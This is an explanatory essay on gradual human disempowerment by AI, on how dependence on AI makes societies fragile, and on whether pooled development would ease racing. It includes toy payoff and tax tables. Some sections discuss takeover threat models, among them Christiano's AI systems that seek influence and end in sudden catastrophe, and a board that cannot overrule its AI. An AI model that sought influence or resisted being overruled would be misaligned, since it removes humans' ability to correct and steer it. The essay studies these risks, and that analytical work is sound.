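# Gradual disempowerment, fragile societies and the case for developing advanced AI jointly instead of in a race

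## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human labour and thinking. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which an AI system turns on its makers and suddenly takes power. In their account, this loss can happen without anyone planning it. Firms, governments and ordinary users each hand over a little more work because AI does it better or more cheaply, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under. The disempowerment claim is that advanced AI could leave societies dependent on it, fragile, and permanently without influence over their own institutions, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

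Companies and states now build AI in rival programmes, and each has a reason to hurry. A separate claim, the pooling claim, is that this reason would weaken if several of them worked in one project under shared governance, meaning agreed rules on who belongs, who votes, who may use the results and who benefits.

Competition connects the two claims. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that it leads nations and corporations to rush the development of AI and to cede control to AI systems. But these two harms come largely from different competitions, so ending one competition would not necessarily prevent both.

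### Why losing influence can count as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and they list a permanent dystopia alongside extinction. A catastrophe can therefore be existential even if nobody dies, but the loss must be permanent. A dictatorship that falls after thirty years, however terrible, doesn't qualify, because later generations can still do something else with the world.

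Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to a case that looks mild, in which the economy grows and people live at today's standard or better on dividends or state transfers, but almost all economic activity serves ends that no human chose. They call this relative disempowerment and count it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own purposes. In absolute disempowerment, the harsher version, people struggle to get land, energy or food even though economic statistics look strong, and extinction becomes a real possibility.

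One can reject their verdict on the mild case without making a factual mistake. Someone who thinks comfort is what matters will find little wrong with relative disempowerment, while someone who values the ability to choose a collective future will find it a disaster. A more practical worry is that people without leverage cannot defend their comfort if it starts to shrink. Unlike the value judgement, that is a prediction and needs evidence.

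People influence institutions in two ways. They have explicit control through acts such as voting and buying, and implicit control because institutions need their work and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if it never holds an election. The disempowerment argument rests mainly on implicit control. Fragility, a separate danger, is the tendency of a tightly connected system to fail widely after a shock that a less connected system would absorb. A society could be fragile even while its people still had plenty of influence.

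### Frontier AI, AGI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Some definitions require the competence of an ordinary person across most tasks, and others require that of a top professional in every field, so two forecasts of AGI for the same year may refer to different things. Neither of the two claims strictly requires AGI. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incremental improvements in AI, and rivals can race as long as they believe there is something to win.

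Compute is the processing capacity available for AI, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it to train a model and again to run the model for users. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI research, put the world total at 17.1 million units and found that it had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Compute matters for any scheme to control the pace of AI because chips are physical objects with few makers and few large owners. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Owners often rent their chips out, however, and Epoch AI also finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is used by others than the top frontier developers.

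### A race with two runners

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than one would if rivals were not competing to arrive first. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose to build carefully or fast, and the first to arrive wins a prize worth 10 (the numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy). If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 on average. If only one goes fast, it is certain to win. But each developer that goes fast also adds some risk of catastrophe, which lowers the average payoff of both A and B by 3.

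| Invented payoffs | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | A 5, B 5 | A −3, B 7 |
| A fast | A 7, B −3 | A −1, B −1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 7 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets −3 by being careful and −1 by going fast. So A goes fast either way, B reasons identically, and they get −1 each when they could have had 5 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing course alone, even though the outcome can be bad for everyone.

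In that table, when A switches from careful to fast while B stays careful, A gains 5 in prize and loses 3 to the added danger, for a net gain of 2. B loses 5 in prize and another 3 to the danger. The 5 passes from B to A, as in any contest, meaning a competition for a prize that an earlier arrival is more likely to win. The 3 that B loses to the danger is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who chose to cause it, and this particular one is called the hazard externality. The real hazard externality would be far larger, because the table leaves out everyone on Earth except A and B.

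A developer gains by going fast only while the prize (5) exceeds its own share of the danger (3). If that share rose to 6, both developers would be careful whatever the other did, even without a treaty or merger. Their choice therefore depends largely on what they believe about the danger and how much they fear losing. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because they believe the alternative is a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The figures are hypothetical, but the example shows how someone could take the danger seriously and still race.

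Hendrycks and colleagues then say that since an arms race benefits nobody, it would be rational for all the parties to cooperate. This doesn't quite follow, because in the table it is rational to want an agreement and also rational to break it.

One of the two broad ways out is a common rule that limits the speed of every developer while they remain separate. A and B then get 5 each, but either could still gain 2 by cheating, so the rule needs inspection and penalties. If inspectors would catch a cheat half the time, the penalty has to exceed 4 to deter cheating.

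Pooled development means that several companies or states build frontier AI in one project, or from one shared body of findings, instead of in rival programmes. If A and B merge and split the prize equally, each gets 5 when the joint project is careful. When it hurries, each still gets 5 in prize but loses 3 to the danger, which leaves 2. Neither partner can gain at the other's expense by hurrying, so the temptation to hurry is gone. This is the pooling claim, and it holds only if the shares stay fixed, neither partner keeps a private programme, and no serious rival remains outside. If one did, the pool and the outsider would race each other as A and B had. Merging also doesn't make the partners care about harm to people who are not partners.

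Public debate easily loses sight of the question of who joins. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, proposes both remedies, but for different countries. The United States and China would slow down and move toward binding rules, while "middle powers", which lack the compute for rival frontier models, would pool their resources in what some call a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory. Such a pool might give its members bargaining power and expertise in testing, but it would leave both front-runners in the race, so his plan relies on the binding rules to change their incentives.

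### Racing to build and competing to adopt

The table describes developers, but most of the parties in the disempowerment argument are users of AI, such as insurers, hospitals, newspapers, ministries and armies. They are deciding whether to keep people in jobs that AI could do. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that delegate to AI, and states that rely on people for defence or regulation to fall behind states that give more power to AI systems. Adoption competition is this pressure on users to replace people with AI because their rivals do.

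Firms deciding whether to automate are in much the same position as developers in a race, but there are thousands of them instead of a handful, which makes the race harder to escape. Developer A bears 3 of the danger it creates, so a large enough danger would restrain it. A firm that automates its claims department bears almost none of the resulting loss of human influence, because that loss is spread over the whole society. Even a manager who fully believed the disempowerment argument would therefore have little selfish reason to hold back.

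If one project, jointly owned by every leading company and government, replaced all the rival AI programmes, an insurer whose competitor had just automated would still face the same pressure to do so too. That pressure might even grow if the joint project offered everyone a cheaper and more trustworthy system. But a sole supplier could also ration access or attach conditions to use, which competing sellers can hardly do without losing customers. Pooling development could therefore increase or reduce disempowerment, depending on powers that a merger alone does not create.

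Competition to develop AI and competition to adopt it reinforce each other. Income from users pays for the next round of chips, and faster development leaves schools, courts and labour markets less time to adjust, so a slower race would give them more time even if the pressure to adopt AI stayed as strong. Governments take part in both, since they compete in AI research and then use the results in their own armies and offices. But the two kinds of competition need different remedies. To restrain adoption, Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI-generated revenue, and they warn that such measures work much less well if only some countries take them. Economies that don't replace people with AI might be overtaken by those that do. This problem calls for common rules on the use of AI, and developing AI in a joint laboratory does not address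 it.

### Who is competing in late 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. In China they are the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones. The two governments compete as well. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race* describes Washington restricting China's access to advanced chips while Beijing limits supplies of rare earth minerals. The United States has far more compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the newest estimate, from October 2026, finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including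 the chips China makes itself. That leaves under a fifth for everyone else. For the first half of 2026 alone, the American share of new compute was 78%, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article on the same research. 80,000 Hours puts the American lead at sixteenfold, while Epoch's figures imply about sevenfold. Differences in counting can produce gaps of that size. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which covers chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones, puts China's share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may account for roughly a third of China's compute. A chip's location also doesn't determine who uses it, because companies can rent capacity abroad.

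### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the case for gradual disempowerment is conceptual argument, which can show that a mechanism is coherent and which premises it needs, but not how fast it works or whether something stronger pushes the other way. Measurements ought to help with those questions, such as wages' share of national income or surveys of how far people defer to AI. But in the early years a slow loss of influence looks much like no loss at all, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that many institutions have no outside reference point to measure against.

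Formal models, such as the toy example in the table above, give exact conditions under which rivals hurry or hold back, but their conclusions hold for players whose payoffs the modeller chose. Experiments put real people or AI systems in simulated races and can reveal behaviour that no modeller assumed, though the stakes are trivial compared with those of a real contest for markets or military advantage. The actions of developers and governments, including the pauses and accords of 2026, involve real stakes, but there is no control group to compare them with, and a company that announces a pause may have undisclosed reasons for it.

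Earlier joint technology projects are evidence that states can share costs, staff and results over decades. They also indicate what tends to break such arrangements. How far this evidence applies to AI depends on whether the older technologies were as profitable and as useful in war as AI. Designs for joint AI development are the weakest evidence about the world because they are proposals. Critics can check whether a design's votes, shares and inspection rights are consistent with each other, but not whether a state that believed it was ahead would sign the agreement or stay in it.

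## How people could lose influence over their own institutions

The argument for gradual disempowerment has several steps, and a reader can accept the early ones and still reject the last. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann, Turan, Krueger and Duvenaud published it in January 2025 and presented it that July at ICML, a major machine learning conference. It begins with the fairly modest claim that economies, governments and other large institutions roughly serve human interests most of the time. Wars and pollution are exceptions, but over the long run people have become richer, longer-lived and far more numerous.

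### Why being needed matters

People have implicit control over institutions that depend on their work, and this protects them in two ways. First, they can withhold that work, as when a strike shuts down a factory. Second, they bring ordinary human preferences to what the institution does, in ways no constitution provides for. A benefits clerk might stretch a rule for a desperate family, or a soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd.

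AI could remove both protections. The central premise of Kulveit and colleagues is that an institution will serve people less well as it relies less on human labour and thinking and more on AI. They add that AI may replace workers partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than a person would. If a company tells forty debt collectors to maximise recoveries, a few will quietly let a widow off her debt. An AI system with the same instruction won't unless somebody builds in leniency, and a company that does so will recover less money than a competitor that doesn't.

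Explicit control, such as voting, can survive all this on paper. But a vote has force because officials carry out the result, voters understand roughly what they are choosing, and leaders who ignore voters face consequences. If software replaces most officials and voters' work no longer matters, those conditions weaken without any change in the law.

Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies treat many of them well, so people evidently don't have to be productive to have influence. But today's workers have reasons to support pensioners, because their own parents are or will be among them and they expect to be old one day themselves. Nobody knows how a state would treat its citizens if nearly all of them did little paid work and nobody had to work to support them.

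### The economy

Firms pay people because they need their work, and they make what people want because people spend their wages on it. This gives ordinary households a small say in what the economy produces. If AI does the work more cheaply, households earn less and lose some of that say.

In relative disempowerment, people direct a smaller share of the economy even if they are no poorer. Suppose, using invented figures, that households spend 60 in an economy of 100. AI then raises output to 600, while households live on dividends or state transfers and still spend 60. They now direct 10% of the economy instead of 60%. The rest goes on chips, power stations and whatever else AI-run firms buy from one another. If those firms also outbid households for land and energy, households can afford less than before, and the disempowerment becomes absolute.

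Earlier machines did not have this effect because the workers they displaced eventually found other work, though it could take a long time. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites "Engel's Pause", the period from 1790 to 1830 when British wages stagnated while output per worker grew rapidly. It also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes an additional worker more productive and workers have the bargaining power to claim part of the gain. AI that could do the new jobs as well as the old ones would probably meet neither condition. Whether AI will be able to do both is the largest open question in the economic part of the argument. According to the paper, the prevailing view among AI researchers is that AI will create jobs and raise wages.

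People could also lose influence while they still hold their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams might outcompete other workers by being more efficient, even if their output reflected human values less faithfully.

### Culture

People make nearly all of the stories, beliefs and tastes that other people adopt. This sets a very loose limit on what can spread, because a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear. Other harmful beliefs can last for centuries, as those behind the witch trials did.

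AI can produce songs, news and arguments in any quantity, choose who sees them, and act as the companion people discuss them with. 80,000 Hours, summarizing the argument, imagines media companies using AI to make increasingly addictive content, which starts as entertainment and becomes a tool of persuasion that can sway elections. Ideas would then spread because they hold attention or suit the systems that distribute them, whether or not they benefit people.

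Culture can change what people want, whereas someone who loses her income still knows what she would have bought. People whose wants had changed in this way might report that they were perfectly satisfied. This makes the cultural part of the argument very hard to test, because there is no record of what they would have wanted otherwise. The claim that people have control to lose is also weakest for culture, since nobody steered it before AI either. Parents already worried about what television was doing to their children's wishes.

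### The state

A ruler who wants to close a parliament needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and tax officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can supply the money, force and administration together, which removes most of the opportunities to refuse.

Citizens could end up with no working way to redirect their government, even if it doesn't look like a dictatorship. Elections could continue, and public services might well run better than they do now. But a minister who wanted to change how the welfare system treats people could find that nobody in the department understands the system well enough to alter it safely, and that the AI that does understand it advises against the change.

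### How one loss leads to another

When one institution goes wrong, people usually use another to repair it. A government breaks up a monopoly, newspapers expose a corrupt government, and customers stop buying a newspaper that lies. The argument depends on whether these repairs would still work if all three domains became less dependent on people at about the same time.

Suppose AI firms come to earn most of a country's income. They can then pay for lobbying and for media that shape opinion on AI policy. A public that has become friendlier to the firms elects a government that lets them automate more, which increases their share of income. A parliament that wanted to reverse this would have to act against its main taxpayers, while relying on AI systems for advice and answering to voters who get their news from AI systems. Improvements could spread in the same way, as when a change in public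 opinion leads to a new law and the law changes how businesses behave. Kulveit and colleagues show that losses of influence can spread between institutions, but not that they will spread faster than repairs.

People can lose influence over their institutions without anyone wanting that result, through steps that each make sense for the person taking them. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a story in which a financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its human rivals, while politicians with AI advisers win elections and keep voters happy. These adopters feel more powerful, and for a time they are, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI's business strategy was better.

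### A state that stops living on wages

Taxation shows how the incentives change. A hypothetical state might tax wages at 35% and income from capital, including AI, at 15%, and leave both rates unchanged while AI takes over people's work.

| Invented figures | Today | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Income from capital and AI | 40 | 105 | 285 |
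| Tax from wages | 21 | 15.75 | 5.25 |
| Tax from capital and AI | 6 | 15.75 | 42.75 |
| Total revenue | 27 | 31.5 | 48 |
| Wages' part of revenue | 78% | 50% | 11% |

Government revenue grows at every stage, but its source changes. A general strike today would threaten 21 of the state's 27 units of revenue, while in the late stage it would threaten about 5 of 48. The state also gets less back from looking after people. Suppose that spending 1 on schools today raises wages by 4 over time. The treasury gets back 1.4, so even a finance minister who cares only about revenue has a reason to fund schools. If the same spending raises wages by only 0.4 in the late stage, the treasury gets back 0.14. Spending 1 on a power station for data centres that adds 10 to AI income would bring in 1.5.

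Raising the tax on wages would not help for long. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a state can collect from labour, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The capital share of income is α, and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when the tax rises. The formula follows from a standard model in which labour always earns the share 1 − α of output. A tax rate t collects t(1 − α) of output, but output shrinks in proportion to (1 − t)^(ε(1 − α)). Revenue peaks at t = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), and multiplying that rate by labour's share gives the formula. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the ceiling is 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, 26% when it is 70%, and under 5% when it is 95%.

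The state must therefore tax AI or do without the revenue, and taxing AI is harder than the table suggests. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income towards capital, which is taxed more lightly than labour. If public services expand with demand, further automation of the public sector adds to fiscal pressure in all but two member states, even though it makes the services cheaper. The model assumes full employment, so it excludes the revenue governments would lose if people lost their jobs.

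A country also has trouble taxing AI that foreigners own. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes robots, which a government can tax where they are located, from AI, whose value lies in intellectual property that a parent company can book in any country. With a 15% tax on robots, AI profits worth 13.1% of output still left the simulated country, and the government collected only 1.5% of output from the whole capital sector. Corporate tax raised almost nothing, but a levy on AI revenue worked much better.

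Irwin and colleagues propose a similar levy, a surcharge on tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill their users) that governments would collect where people use the AI. This might keep the government funded, but a state that relied on token taxes would have less reason to care whether its citizens had work. This concern is smaller because the tax would fall only on final consumption, so revenue would still depend on citizens having enough money to buy AI services. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to the period when people remain the main consumers.

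"Gradual Disempowerment" compares the late stage of disempowerment to rentier states, which live on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on their citizens' work, and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. In theory, rulers funded by oil have little reason to bargain with taxpayers. Gulf monarchies still spend heavily on their citizens, but the rulers decide on the spending themselves, and it discourages political opposition. Norway already had a strong parliament and a working tax office when it found oil, and it has remained a democracy. Political scientists disagree about whether oil produces autocracy or only helps existing autocrats survive.

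If Norway is a guide, institutions that are strong when the money arrives can keep it for the public, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But even the richest oil state needs soldiers and police who will obey, and AI might do their work too. A government also controls an oil field more securely than it controls a company that can move its profits abroad, so the company might be the one that stops depending on the public. The comparison supports only the limited point that a state's income can stop depending on its people's work, and that rulers tend to notice when it does. It doesn't cover the possibility of AI systems gaining power themselves, because in every oil state the people who gained it were human.

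### Christiano's earlier version

Six years before Kulveit and colleagues, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in two parts. His *What failure looks like* (2019) rejected the picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A company can easily measure its profits but not whether its customers are better off, and a police force can easily measure reported crime but not whether people are safe. As the systems improve, these measures keep improving even after they stop tracking anything people care about. In the second part, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

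The first part closely resembles gradual disempowerment, but Christiano explained in the discussion below the post that he was describing what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did as its operator asked. Christiano also expected the slow phase to last perhaps about a year before something more like a robot takeover. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

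### Would an AI for everyone fix this?

The most hopeful objection starts from Christiano's condition. If AI systems do what their users want, each person could have one that reads every bill, spots every trick and argues their case better than any member of parliament does now. Institutions represent people badly today partly because people are too busy to watch them, and AI could do that for them. People with a trustworthy AI would presumably ask it whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless.

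Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on such AI delegates but don't think they would remove the danger. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, found it hard to tell whether the researchers doubt that everyone would get a loyal AI even if the technology existed, or think that people would lose influence even if everyone had one.

Loyal AI advisers might not be enough to preserve people's influence. One plausible concern is unequal access. A government might keep the most capable models for itself, and people without money might get worse advisers than the companies they deal with. Even an excellent adviser can do only so much for someone who has nothing to offer and nothing to withhold. A loyal AI also advises one client at a time, and its honest advice to a shopkeeper whose rivals have automated would be to automate too. AI delegates could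 help people make binding agreements with one another, which would be a real gain, but those agreements would have to cover the competitors who benefit most from staying out.

Much depends on whether keeping people in charge is a one-time setback or a yearly one. Suppose one of two equal countries hands everything over to AI, while the other uses 10% of its resources once to make sure that its AI is accountable to its citizens. The second country stays at 90% of its rival's size, which is probably enough to survive. If human control instead shrinks it by 5% relative to its rival every year, it is down to 36% of its rival's size after twenty years and 8% after fifty. Optimists about alignment tend to expect a one-time loss, because an AI aligned with its owners' goals can compete as hard as any other. Kulveit and colleagues expect a yearly loss. Nobody has measured either, and the answer might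 differ between an insurer and an army.

### Keeping the shares and the votes

People can own a company without doing its work. A shareholder can let AI make every decision and still collect the profits. Shareholders, directors and presidents generally like power and would not knowingly vote themselves out of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses this reasoning to defend its proposal for "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would operate under human owners. Owners are not naturally inclined to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own projects. People would also keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments could redistribute the gains, especially to people who lose their jobs.

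Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a legal right matters only to the extent that its holder can use it. A board can keep all its legal powers and still be unable to overrule its AI without the share price collapsing. Owners rely on courts and police to protect their property, so if the state is automated, they own that property on the state's terms. Votes can redistribute income, but Kulveit and colleagues think the economic power of AI firms would eventually influence voting too.

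The objection about ownership is a strong answer to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control. As long as some people can direct what AI systems do, someone is in charge, and defenders of the claim have to explain why those people would fail to notice their own influence declining. The objection is much less reassuring for everyone else, because shares are very unequally held. If a few thousand owners directed everything, almost everyone would be disempowered.

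### Noticing and turning back

A gradual loss of influence leaves people time to react. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the damage, such as feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo it, he thought, they would soon lose nearly everything else. He therefore considered a long, slow decline unstable and expected the world to end up at one of these two extremes.

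Christiano said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and the system could stop them from dismantling it. By then, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI with no wish to go back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an obstacle that arises earlier. Institutions delegate more because human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside an algorithm. People then lose the skills they no longer practise, until they can't contest what the systems do.

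Both answers describe how people could become unable to regain lost influence, but neither shows that this must happen. Countries have rebuilt lost skills before, usually at great expense and in wartime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes how much influence people have at a given moment from whether they have any realistic means of regaining it. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both. Most of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues concerns how much influence people have, and they offer much less support for the claim that the loss would be permanent.

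### The missing social conflict

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that people would slide into this condition without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he examines a family of gradual scenarios, chiefly those by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He argues that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside a steady loss of human influence. The clearest statement of that assumption comes from another paper in the family, Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI, which allows for no outside disruption except limited resources. His evidence against Kulveit and colleagues is less direct. He says they extend current trends and incentives into the future and take people's present attitudes for granted.

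Jedlička calls this technological determinism, meaning that the scenarios treat technology as driving change and society as only reacting to it. Both main papers describe feedback between institutions that makes matters worse, but he finds no account of feedback that would slow the process down. He attributes this omission to the papers' reliance on systems theory, which sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and people's capacity to act.

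Jedlička then lists social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on their beliefs about a technology, and this can affect the outcome, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Beliefs can also turn into organised movements. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. Early choices can lock in a direction for decades, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for railways. Europe, China and the United States have different institutions and may adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and carers, while others will resent being managed and push back.

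He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a break in the life of a society that comes from the expectation of transformative AI and can happen before the technology arrives. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation alone would not qualify. A forecast of disempowerment could therefore provoke a reaction that helps prevent it.

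Jedlička concludes that gradual disempowerment is possible but unlikely to happen smoothly. He thinks the future probably branches, with some branches ending in much the condition that Kulveit and colleagues fear. He accepts that events could follow their scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He also admits that he hasn't specified when any of his mechanisms would be decisive.

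His critique most weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global. If even one large region kept people in charge and prospered, humanity would not have lost its influence everywhere, and others could copy what worked. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that regions adopting AI faster would put constant pressure on such a region, so the dispute again depends on how much a region loses each year by keeping people in control.

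The critique does less damage to the core of the argument, because people can resist and still fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. In his own historical examples, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he grants that the direct effect was often short-lived. Several of the mechanisms he describes could also speed up the loss of influence, since attachment to AI companions and a bloc of voters who depend on the industry for their income would both make AI harder to restrain.

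Timing therefore matters more than whether people resist. Jedlička points out that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may organise better than hand-weavers could, and that some have started to do so. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI while the studios still needed them to write scripts.

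## How dependence on AI could make societies fragile

If a society depends on its AI systems as much as Hollywood's studios depended on their writers, a software fault, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy could bring it to a halt.

### Fragile worlds and vulnerable worlds

*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will rise until a shock large enough for complete collapse becomes almost certain. No single technology has to be dangerous for this to happen. Each one makes something cheaper or better but also adds to the things that must keep working. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and a farmer whose horse died could borrow one next door. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that control its irrigation. If those servers go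 down, neighbouring farms probably lose access too.

Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of its assumptions is false. It assumes that at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, keeps giving up resilience for efficiency. It also assumes that resources stay scarce enough to make spare capacity a real expense, and that some weaknesses remain hard to find, since engineers can fix the ones they know about.

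Fragile systems lead to collapse only if people cannot return to simpler technology and failures either spread from system to system or start from a weak point that many systems share. Failures must also be rare, because people who own a system that breaks every month learn to keep backups. If it breaks only every thirty years, they can build far more on top of it than they could repair. Manheim therefore thinks that moderate spending on reliability can increase the danger by making failures rarer and larger. He expects firms to spend too little in any case, because a company can lose no more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to others.

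The hypothesis gives no time frame, so "almost certain" is less alarming than it sounds. A constant risk of 0.1% a year compounds to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. Even a small risk that never falls will eventually produce a collapse, but we can infer little from this about the coming century.

Manheim wrote the paper as an addition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make civilization's devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic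 default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing harm, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. His threshold for devastation is lower than existential catastrophe, and the death of 15% of the world's population would meet it, as would a fall of more than half in world output that lasted over a decade.

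A fragile world can collapse under the combined effects of many beneficial or mixed technologies, the white and grey balls in Bostrom's urn, without a black ball that destroys civilisation by itself. The contrast is a little less sharp than the urn suggests, because Bostrom also describes a vulnerability in which a great many people each do slight damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. But a farmer who installs better irrigation does no damage until the system stops. The remedies therefore differ. Bostrom discusses stronger global governance, along with surveillance and policing thorough enough to stop any small group. Manheim agrees that governance and limits on technology could help, but policing would not, since nobody in his scenario has to intend harm. He would direct more research towards technologies that make societies resilient.

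### Many small harms and one shock

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction for AI. Decisive risk is the possibility that one sudden, large event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, leads to an existential catastrophe. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

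Her scenario is set in 2040. Faked recordings have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who already distrust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars while each state is busy with its own emergency. A world without these earlier problems might have repaired the grid and recovered.

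The trigger accounts for only part of the danger. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) observe that early research often equated a risk with its hazard, such as an asteroid, and neglected how well the world would cope. Kasirzadeh's remedy, which follows from the same point, is central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data on how harms combine.

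Accumulated harms could plausibly turn a bad shock into a terrible one, but Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest at its last step, where it assumes that the result would be irreversible. She answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that none was as interconnected as ours, and cites the spread of COVID-19. Interconnection explains why a collapse might reach everywhere, but not why the survivors would never rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the failure to recover as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, partly because people live in scattered places and in very different circumstances.

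### Ten services on one model

Whether failures coincide matters as much as how often they happen. Suppose that a city has ten services, among them ambulance dispatch, payments and water treatment, and that each is down on 1% of days. If a different AI model runs each service and their failures are independent, all ten work on 0.99¹⁰ of days, or 90.4%. At least one is down on the other 9.6%. Manheim gives the general formula for a system that needs every one of its parts, where Fᵢ is the failure rate of part i:

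1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

If ten services each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If one model runs all ten and is down on 1% of days, they all fail together on those days.

| Expected over 1,000 days | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Days of service lost, all services added up | 100 | 100 |
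| Days with at least one service down | about 96 | 10 |
| Days with two or more down | about 4 | 10 |
| Days with all ten down | practically none | 10 |

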